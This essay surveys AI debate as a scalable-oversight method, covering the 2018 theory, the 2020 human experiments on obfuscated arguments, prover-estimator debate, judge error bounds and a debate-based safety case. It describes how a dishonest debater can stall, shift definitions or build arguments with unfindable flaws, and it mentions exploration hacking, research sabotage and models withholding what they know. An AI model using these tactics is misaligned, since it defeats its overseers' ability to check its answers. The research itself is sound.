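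A dishonest debater can also stall by repeatedly raising problems that sound serious. Its opponent needs a round to answer each one, so the judge may run out of time and go with her first impression.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of the speakers and seeing whether the result changes. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. The test would catch the problem with the light switches but not with the machine, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order.

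Short debates can do better with some kinds of evidence. If the arguments are independent pros and cons, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and each side does best to use its strongest points. The judge's error then depends only on the arguments the two sides have left out. Short debates can also come close to the truth if each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. In one version of the model, 25 rounds are enough to get within one unit of the right answer if such facts can change it by at most 32 units in total.

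The main reply to the unfair and unstable examples is that real debaters could do more than reveal single facts. Kovařík and Carey themselves point out that debaters in the 2018 proposal can make general claims and be held to them. The honest debater could say that all 20 parts work and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge would then need to inspect only that part. For the light, a debater could say whether the number of raised switches in each half is odd or even, and five rounds of halving would narrow the dispute to one switch. I think this reply succeeds for both examples, but it depends on a general claim that an opponent can challenge on a specific point, so the question must still break into parts.

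### What to tell the judge

The reply also depends on how the judge interprets an unanswered challenge, which the 2018 instructions leave unclear. A judge can't reward the most useful true statement if she doesn't know which statements are true. At the end of the debate about the 1,024 numbers, she has seen one number and heard many claims about sums she can't check. If she believes only what she has verified, she has learned almost nothing about the total. She can trust an unchallenged figure only if she thinks the other side would have caught a false one, and early in training neither system is good enough to do that.

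Simple rules don't obviously fix this. If every unrefuted statement counts as true, the best strategy is to speak last. If the first debater to be caught in a falsehood loses, Alice is safest stating her total and refusing to break it down, since every further figure gives Bob something to attack.

Christiano's answer is to make the rule depend on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, the judge gives her best guess. If rounds remain and neither side disputes a claim, she assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. If one side disputes it, the debate moves to that claim, with one round fewer, and she decides on that claim alone. Under this rule Alice can't refuse to explain her total, because a debater who offers a justification that survives challenge will beat one who offers none.

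Christiano accepted that the assumption would be false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, when a claim goes undisputed, the judge can infer only that neither side expected to gain much by disputing it. If two conflicting answers can both survive a debate of a given length, the judge still has to decide what to believe. Christiano described how much she can infer in that case as the open research question.

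## The 2020 experiments: false arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem about debate assumes that the honest side can always find the lie. In 2019 and 2020 a small team at OpenAI ran debates between people and came to doubt this. The arguments they couldn't refute are still the main reason to think a system may reach correct conclusions it can't justify to a judge.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the work of late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water, does the water level change when it melts? (It stays the same.)

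The team wanted questions that debaters understood well but attentive judges often got wrong. A question about a slinky spring caused trouble because videos showed what the spring does, but nobody on the team could explain why. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was "I've seen it happen". This kind of knowledge later proved central to the case for a gap.

At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, but even very smart, motivated people who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question did not reliably reach the truth. The team then stopped looking for a small statistical advantage. They aimed instead for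 judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes, and for the people playing the liar to feel at a fundamental disadvantage.

### Evasion and ambiguity

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid committing to a clear position. When the honest debater asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would behave the same way, its opponent claimed not to know what "density varying" meant and asked a question of its own. The judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

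The team responded by dividing the debate into structured rounds. Each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, and Barnes explained to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, why it shouldn't be the judge. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can only guess where to look, but the physicists may know. In a later version of the rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score to make the choice. An honest debater can expect to earn this back by exposing the flaw, while a dishonest one loses more of its score each time it chooses to attack a sound argument.

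Structured rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because the judge now saw claims with little of their context. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. When challenged, it says that five of them are no greater than 10, although only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). It gets to five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second group contains two primes only if "between" includes 5, which has then been counted twice; otherwise it contains only 7. The debater tries to use whichever meaning suits the current challenge. In the physics debates, one debater did the same with "the iceberg", which sometimes included the air inside and sometimes didn't.

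The remedy was *cross-examination*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which challenge is coming, so it can't choose the meaning that would avoid it. The honest debater attacks the count if the copy says that "between" excludes 5, and the addition if it says that 5 is included. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

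Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes, such as bringing in a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate. Copying a language model is easy because, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out, one can ask the same model the question with the debate's earlier messages removed from its input.

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination extends the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to *NEXP*. NEXP is a much looser version of NP. It contains the problems whose solutions, which may be exponentially long, a computer can check in an exponential number of steps. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a long computation whose every stage takes a billion digits to describe. Alice can describe a stage to the judge only vaguely, so she can change what her description means whenever Bob says that one half of the computation contains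 an error. With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice for single digits, so she has to keep to one version of every stage or risk contradicting herself.

The team also fixed other problems, including one with exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. A judge who picks the better answer once the truth is known will prefer the exaggeration 98 times in 100. The new rules scored probabilities so that the exaggerator gained a little in those 98 cases and lost much more in the other two.

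By August 2020 the debate rules seemed good enough for adversarial testing. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the liar against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. She thought the honest side should win if it understood why its answer was good and had practised a little.

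### Obfuscated arguments

The 2019 account already describes a case these rules don't deal with. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

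She might have won by telling the judge about the perpetual motion machine. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate was meant to avoid.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this was a general problem and that they had no fix for it. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The argument has so many steps, and so few flawed ones, that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

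The judge can't simply dismiss such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. A true conclusion may also need a long argument that a single bad step would ruin, and a dishonest opponent can then claim that the argument contains an error it can't find. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says that an error is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who says the opposite. Checking a step rarely helps her tell the two cases apart, because the step will be right if the argument is honest and almost certainly right if it is obfuscated.

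Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error, and she would need to check 500 to have an even chance. She does much better if the conclusion can be false only when many steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 random checks will find at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or can survive a few mistakes.

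The judge's own doubts also add up. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and she is 99 per cent sure of each, she should be only 74 per cent sure that they are all correct (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). At 95 per cent per step, this falls to 21 per cent. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

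This makes it hard to have both soundness and completeness. A judge who accepts long arguments in which nobody can point to an error will accept the obfuscated ones, but if she rejects all such arguments, she also rejects true conclusions that have no shorter support. The honest debater may lose because it can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument, even if it explains its own case perfectly and the judge can evaluate any single step.

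*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for the dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, since a procedure that always ends in a draw is useless.

### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large, unknown primes. Mathematicians can still show that it isn't prime, because some tests detect a composite number without finding its factors.

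The honest debater runs such a test and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and divides the possible factors into two ranges. It claims that the lower range contains no factor, and that the upper range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it always could, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

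The honest debater can reply, "One of your two claims must be wrong, because my test shows the number is composite." Its opponent can likewise answer, "One of the steps in your proof must be wrong, because I have shown the number is prime."

Barnes and Christiano say they don't believe this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be some evidence that it has none, while failing to find the factors would be very little evidence that none exist. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check the whole proof, and Barnes later told Filan that the proof wouldn't be very long.

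The example shows that an argument with a flaw nobody can find is possible, but not that a judge would confuse it with an honest one. Barnes and Christiano rely on their physics debates for the second claim. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and a judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest argument. They credit Irving and others with seeing years earlier that the best play might be too hard to compute. They added the observation that this comes up often in ordinary-language arguments about ordinary mechanics.

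The evidence for this observation is weak. *Debate update* gives no figures for how often judges were fooled. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically". In April 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. They had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that someone with practice could produce them in general. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think this should necessarily convince other people. The 2020 result is an informed judgement by the people who ran the debates, not a measured failure rate, and it doesn't show how well an honest debater could do against such arguments after months of practice.

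### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever internal representations would let real systems handle arguments that would be exponentially long in human terms, without the unlimited computing power that the earlier results assume. The debaters could then unpack only the part in dispute. Barnes and Christiano came to think that this hope was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only the polynomial amount of computation allowed in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

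*MA* stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur one written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in a polynomial number of steps, with the help of random choices such as coin flips. A problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

- If the claim is true, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, he accepts any proof with probability at most 1/3.

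These are completeness and soundness again, and Arthur can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the check. MA contains NP, the case where Arthur flips no coins, and lies within PSPACE. In the 2018 theorem, a single statement from Alice was enough for NP. So with limited debaters, the long exchange that was supposed to reach PSPACE or NEXP may add very little to what a judge can trust.

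Another reader of *Debate update* proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could then find the contradiction or the unsupported sentence. The reply agreed that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it works only when the argument is short enough to write down, which limits it to problems in MA.

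That may still be a great deal, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through an argument of a million steps, which no person would finish reading. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate may let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided. But they worry that these arguments must be small compared with the computing power used in training, and they believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

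The difficulty also arises in *iterated amplification*, another of Christiano's proposals, in which a model answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for copies of itself. If some of those questions are ones the model can't answer, the final answer may be wrong, and people can't always tell a bad division from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions.

### Reasons that rest on experience

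An important decision may have no manageable argument because experts cannot always demonstrate to a layperson what they are justified in believing. Barnes and Christiano think an expert is justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer in many more situations than those in which she can also write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that shows a layperson that the answer is 90 per cent likely. The argument can use only steps that the layperson can understand and verify.

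Part of the difference comes from concepts that let an expert reason briefly, where a layperson who lacks them needs pages of simpler reasoning. Christiano's 2016 demand that an explanation introduce any unfamiliar concepts was meant to address this. But the expert may trust a concept because it has worked well for her, even though she can't derive it from anything simpler.

Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics. One debater says that a problem is best approached through the conservation of energy, because this has usually worked better than adding up forces. The other says that in its experience forces have worked better. Neither has a logical argument. In principle, the debate could go through their past problems. One side would claim a success rate for each half of the problems, and the opponent would dispute one of the two rates. But someone whose intuition comes from a thousand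 problems probably hasn't kept a record of which method worked on each.

This obstacle is more specific than Polanyi's tacit knowledge. An inarticulate expert may still have a good argument, and Barnes and Christiano's honest debater does try to construct one. Because the judge can't use the debater's intuitions, the debater has to argue through a longer series of simpler claims, where it may be no better than anyone else at spotting an error. The honest argument then looks as artificial as the dishonest one. The judge can't catch a liar by noticing that nobody would really believe the conclusion for the reasons given, because this may be true of the honest side too.

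An obfuscated argument can work even when a skilled debater notices that something is wrong with it, as long as she can't explain the flaw to the judge. A reader suggested that the honest debater should then start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but added that the debater's reason may be that she has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, and debate handles reasons like that badly. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes sense when an argument in mechanics was "a bit fishy", but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looked like.

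The objection is still a good one. If the expert's suspicions had usually proved right, the judge might learn to trust such a feeling without understanding it. But she would then be relying on the expert's track record, as Goldman's novices do, rather than on the explanation.

### Inherent, or only too expensive?

None of this shows that some truths are impossible to explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, gives a reason to doubt that such truths exist. According to the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, a standard computer can simulate any other computational process with at most a polynomial loss of speed. If human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, it should be possible to rewrite the AI's reasoning in steps that people can judge, with only a polynomial increase in length.

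A human version that is "only polynomially" longer can still be far too long to check. If it needs the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, and a person checking one per second would need more than 31,000 years. The post suggests that the human version could be about as long as all the data the system was trained on, while the system uses a quick rule of thumb learned from that data.

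The post's appeal to the thesis also assumes that a procedure built from human judgements can reproduce each answer the system's rule of thumb gives. It needs this assumption because checking every multiplication inside a neural network with a calculator would show only that the network outputs "yes", not that "yes" is correct. If the system learned its rule from experience, the procedure might have to include that experience, example by example. On that assumption, a justification exists, and the obstacle is the time and effort it would take.

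This kind of gap may not close as systems improve. A stronger honest debater can search longer for the flaw, but a stronger dishonest one can produce a longer argument, and the honest debater's work may grow much faster. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe how a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation to force the honest one to solve an intractable problem. Their protocol reduces the difficulty under certain stability assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) still listed obfuscated arguments as a subject of active research.

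How often the problem arises depends on how easily a liar can hide a flaw. A reader of the 2024 post noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread suspicion thinly over many steps. This is easy when the argument is about the factors of a large number, but it may be hard in many fields, and people may be able to know that it is. Even a translator whose work nobody else could check might find it hard to lie for long without contradicting themselves. The reply was that weaker versions of the problem are common, since a system can often stop at its best answer so far while knowing that more work would improve it. In those cases, giving the opponent more time may be enough to settle the matter. Factoring is harder because there is almost no partial progress between knowing nothing about a factor and having it.

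Barnes also thought that AI systems might be better than people at keeping track of their reasons. People may forget how they reached a conclusion because they have rarely needed to remember, whereas debate rewards a system for being able to explain itself. But she didn't expect this to help a system justify rules of thumb it had learned from huge amounts of data. An efficient system would have thrown away the record of how well each rule had done on each example, and she thought it was unreasonable to demand that it remember.

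## Protocols designed against unfindable flaws, 2023 to 2026

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. The 2020 experiments suggested that without it, an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong and still lose, because it can't find the flaw. Since 2023, researchers have looked for rules under which a debater with realistic computing power can win by being honest. The most direct attempt protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects some true conclusions.

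### Halving a million steps

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, examines how much computation an honest debater needs. Its simplest protocol resembles the dispute over the 1,024 numbers, except that Alice and Bob disagree about a program's output.

Suppose the program runs for 1,048,576 steps. Alice says that it ends with "yes", and Bob, who is honest, says "no". Alice writes down the complete state of the program halfway through, after step 524,288. Bob has run the program himself, so he can compare her state with the real one. If hers is wrong, her error is in the first half. If it is right, the error is in the second half, because her final answer is still wrong. Bob names the faulty half, and Alice writes down the program's state at the middle of that half.

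Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 halvings leave a single step that starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one. The judge checks that the 20 or so states Alice has written down are valid, and checks that one step.

Some steps can be questions for a person, such as whether a summary is fair. In the full version of the protocol, people answer only a fixed number of these questions, however long the computation is. The result also covers computations that involve chance and human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. The honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T* for a computation of *T* steps. Here that is roughly 21 million steps, enough to beat even an opponent with unlimited computing power.

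Bob can always name the faulty half because he can run the disputed computation. Relying on this is also the main limitation, because the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge correct with enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote that a model submitting a large software change would have to document how and why every part of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

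An expert's rule of thumb, learned from thousands of cases, may have no such documentation. The protocol also doesn't help when the liar's argument represents a computation that nobody could finish. If Alice claims that a 617-digit number has no factors in some range, Bob can't check every number in that range. The slides for a talk on the paper list obfuscated arguments as future work.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar protocols in which a single system answers the verifier's questions without an opponent. It too concerns computations that call on outside judgements.

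### Paying for probabilities instead of flaws

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, relieves Bob of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening payment with the probability that Bob has given to her answer.
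2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a probability for the claim itself.
4. If the implied probability differs from the one he gave before, money changes hands. Suppose he first said 90 per cent and his new figures imply 60. Alice gains 0.3 of the stake on average if she said "too high", and loses 0.3 if she said "too low".
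5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and a higher stake. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim, and the payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. He can therefore lose by contradicting himself or by misjudging a claim that reaches the human, but only if Alice can tell in which direction he is wrong.

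The 617-digit number shows why this helps. Bob has run a test and knows that the number isn't prime, so he gives Alice's claim that it is prime a probability of zero. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges, equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither does. Under the older rules Bob would have to choose a range, and he would often choose the wrong one. Now he can say that each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that they can't both be true. This is consistent with the zero he gave her original claim, so he isn't penalised.

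Alice has to pick a range and say whether 50 per cent is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the factor is either, she is right half the time, and her gains and losses cancel out. Further halving doesn't help her, because Bob can keep dividing his uncertainty between the parts.

If Alice does know where the flaw is, she could take advantage of a Bob who doesn't. The proof therefore lets Bob use more computing power than Alice and consult her strategy as often as he needs. It shows that some such Bob can give probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. The computing power he needs rises at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so each round can have only a few. The proof's method for constructing him also requires the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar Bob.

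### Arguments that survive a mistake

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. For completeness, if Alice can answer the original question and every subclaim her argument might raise, and the argument is *stable*, she can secure a known minimum average reward however clever or dishonest Bob is. For soundness, some strategy for Bob limits Alice's average reward in proportion to how often her answers are right, with a small margin of error, even if her arguments are obfuscated and unstable. Together, these results mean Alice earns the highest reward by answering correctly, provided that Bob adapts well to whatever she does.

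An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It is stable to degree *ρ* if, for every *ε*, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

Suppose all nine laboratory tests of a water supply found lead, and Alice claims that most of them did. Her conclusion fails only if at least five of her nine subclaims are wrong. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is 0.09, so five or more can occur at most 1.8 per cent of the time, and the argument has a *ρ* of 1.8.

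Suppose that she has a correct proof that needs all nine of its steps. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the conclusion has a 9 per cent chance of failing, so the argument has a *ρ* of 9. If the debate's rules assume a *ρ* of 2, the laboratory tests qualify but the proof doesn't.

With *ρ* set to 2 and a single round of subclaims, the opening payment is at most 0.25 and the last stake is 1. Suppose Bob dishonestly assigns Alice's true conclusion a probability of zero and chooses his other probabilities to fit.

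| | Nine laboratory tests | Nine-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims that must fail to overturn the conclusion | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of being false that Bob must give each subclaim, if he spreads the doubt evenly | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| What Alice earns if Bob is honest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| What Alice earns if Bob denies the conclusion | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Bob loses money if he denies the tests, because he has to be badly wrong about at least one of them, and Alice can take that one to the human. He saves money if he denies the proof, because he can say that exactly one of the nine steps is false and that he doesn't know which one. He is then only slightly wrong about each step.

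With five levels of nine steps each, Bob's error about any single claim at the bottom falls to 1 in 59,049. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for the honest proof as for an obfuscated argument with one unfindable flaw among 59,049 claims. If the rules rewarded Alice well for the honest proof, they would have to reward her well for the obfuscated argument too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint of the theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

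### Does this solve the problem?

In the earlier recursive debates, obfuscation threatened both soundness and completeness. Prover-estimator debate keeps soundness and gives up some completeness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, before the correction, described the protocol as "safe for all queries but useful only for stable queries".

How much is lost depends on how many important conclusions have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are fairly hopeful about science and law, where many pieces of uncertain evidence often support the same conclusion. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training would reward her for finding it. Mathematical proofs are the obvious exception. A future protocol might require proofs that a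 computer can check in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, and leave less exact claims to debate.

Stability is a precise version of an idea Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, that of an argument that can survive a few mistakes. The new protocol provides a way to use such arguments without searching them for flaws. But the theorem doesn't settle their larger worry, that many important decisions have no such argument. Nobody yet knows whether a better protocol could work without stability.

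The soundness guarantee concerns average payments over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The protocol also doesn't include cross-examination. The safety case sketch points out that Alice might define a term differently in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "between" in 2019. If people judge only the claim at the bottom, they may never see the inconsistency.

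The protocol makes progress on one form of the problem by removing the liar's advantage when neither side can find the flaw, if training produces a good enough Bob. It doesn't help an honest system whose only argument is long and fragile.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

In a separate line of work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. She may inspect the original problem and anything the debaters have written, and only the bits she inspects count, however long the debate is.

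The basic method is a form of cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of 1,048,576 simple logic gates could compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has lied about the answer, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of one such gate. The judge reads only 23 bits, compared with the more than a million Alice wrote down. Twenty of them identify the gate, one is its output and two are its inputs.

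The same method works for the judge's own calculations. If she would need a long calculation to decide who won a debate, Alice can write it out and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The main result is that a judge can decide essentially every problem in PSPACE by inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which adds a limited amount of precomputed help for each problem size.

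The judge can't do much better. If she reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are at most 2ᵏ different bits she could end up reading. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit problem, she needs to read about 20. Choosing bits at random would reduce that by at most about three.

The paper gives "around 20" as the number of bits needed for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. This is somewhat optimistic as a general figure. If checking the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates, the same method needs about 43 bits, which is still remarkably few.

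However, the number of bits a judge reads doesn't measure how much a person has to understand. The judge in the proof looks up an address and checks one logic gate. A minister can't decide whether an argument about particle physics is sound by reading 23 zeros and ones, unless somebody has already turned "sound" into a circuit that everyone accepts. The count leaves out the time needed to learn what a claim means, read its context and reach a decision. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems debaters with limited computing power, questions about human values, and judges whose workings the debaters can't see.

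### A judge who makes mistakes

All these protocols assume that the final human judgement is correct, or at least correct on average. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead considers a person who sometimes gets a check wrong. She questions a single language model, which may be trying to deceive her, about one fixed claim.

In their example, the model claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser has made her own list of 100 requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". She repeatedly draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with her records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

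How many passes are enough? Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let *c* be the smallest chance that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every check she bungles is a pass, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

If the schedule has one conflict, a random draw misses it 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 0.991 chance that the schedule passes each check. To bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent, she needs 332 random checks in a row to pass. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would catch the conflict at least 99 per cent of the time. Random checks are weak here because a single bad item makes the claim false, which is also why the nine-step proof is unstable.

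Longer reviews also put true claims at greater risk of rejection. A good schedule is sure to be accepted only if the model answers adequately every time and the organiser makes no mistakes. With *n* checks, and a chance *a* that an honest model answers adequately, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is (*ac*)ⁿ. Even if *a* is 1, this is practically zero after 332 checks. The review must therefore be long enough for soundness but short enough for completeness, and sometimes no length satisfies both.

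Smaller checks do better when each has a good chance of exposing an error. Suppose the model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The user could redo the multiplication or use a test that multiplies each matrix by a short random list of numbers and compares the results. The test catches a wrong answer at least half the time, and she can repeat it. Zhang and colleagues compare their guarantees for both methods at the same total effort, with targets of accepting at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

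| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets, but this result depends on assumed human error rates. If the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as assumed, it also meets both targets.

No people took part in the research. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a second language model played the questioner, but it chose its own questions instead of following the prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 hard science questions, it accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers unchanged, and 101 of 151 right ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer (134 of 417) than a right one (24 of 96).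 But when Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the harder test, it accepted 73.5 per cent of right answers and 36.9 per cent of wrong ones.

The figures don't measure human error rates, but they show that questioning is not enough if the questioner can't carry out a useful check. To use the theorem, someone has to establish *c* for real people. An average success rate is not sufficient, because the bound must hold even after a dialogue in which the model has made the next check as confusing as it can.

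### From a theorem to a working system

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes what a safety case that relied on debate would need. Its example is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research inside an isolated data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

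The debate would have to train the agent to be honest, and the sketch depends on at least these conditions:

- **Training finds the best strategies.** A model might avoid trying some arguments so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The sketch calls the lack of any reliable guarantee against this a major gap.
- **The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.** If it needs stability to do so, enough of the questions that matter must have stable arguments.
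- **The truth can win by argument.** A good researcher's sense of which experiment to try may come from long experience and be hard to defend step by step. False claims, meanwhile, must not be able to win through shifting definitions.
- **The human judgements are good enough.** Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. A model will probably stand in for the human judges most of the time, and it has to imitate them faithfully.
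- **Honesty lasts after training.** The sketch proposes to keep debating the agent's work and retraining it while it is in use.
- **A few errors are tolerable.** The debate can at best limit the share of wrong answers, so it must take many bad actions to cause serious harm.

According to the sketch, the argument is not strong with current techniques. The sketch's last condition would also rule out Christiano's accelerator, even if the others held, because a government that builds one accelerator needs to be right about that design, whereas a company can discard an occasional bad research paper.

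## What models know but do not say, 2022 to 2026

Every debate protocol described so far needs an honest debater that tells the judge what it knows. If Bob can see which half of a computation contains Alice's error, he names that half. A real language model may instead have information about a flaw in an answer, or about what led it to the answer, and omit it from its explanation. A more careful judge would not solve this problem, because she can't evaluate information she isn't given.

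Here, a model "knows" something if researchers can show that it has the information, for example because the information affects how the model performs on another task.

### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared three abilities of language models at OpenAI. *Generation* is producing an answer, *discrimination* is telling good answers from bad ones, and *critique* is stating what is wrong with an answer. In one example, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a king, and one summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. Discrimination requires only answering "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw, while a critique has to point out that the kingdom is in a video game.

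The team trained five models of different capability on human examples of all these tasks, mostly using summaries of short texts. Each model learned the tasks together, so if it could detect a flaw when rating an answer, it should also have been able to detect it when writing a critique.

The team put the abilities on one scale by measuring how much each would improve a choice between two answers from the same model. For generation, the choice is random. For discrimination, the model estimates how likely each answer is to be flawed, and the answer with the lower estimate wins. For critique, the model criticises both answers, people rate how valid and serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

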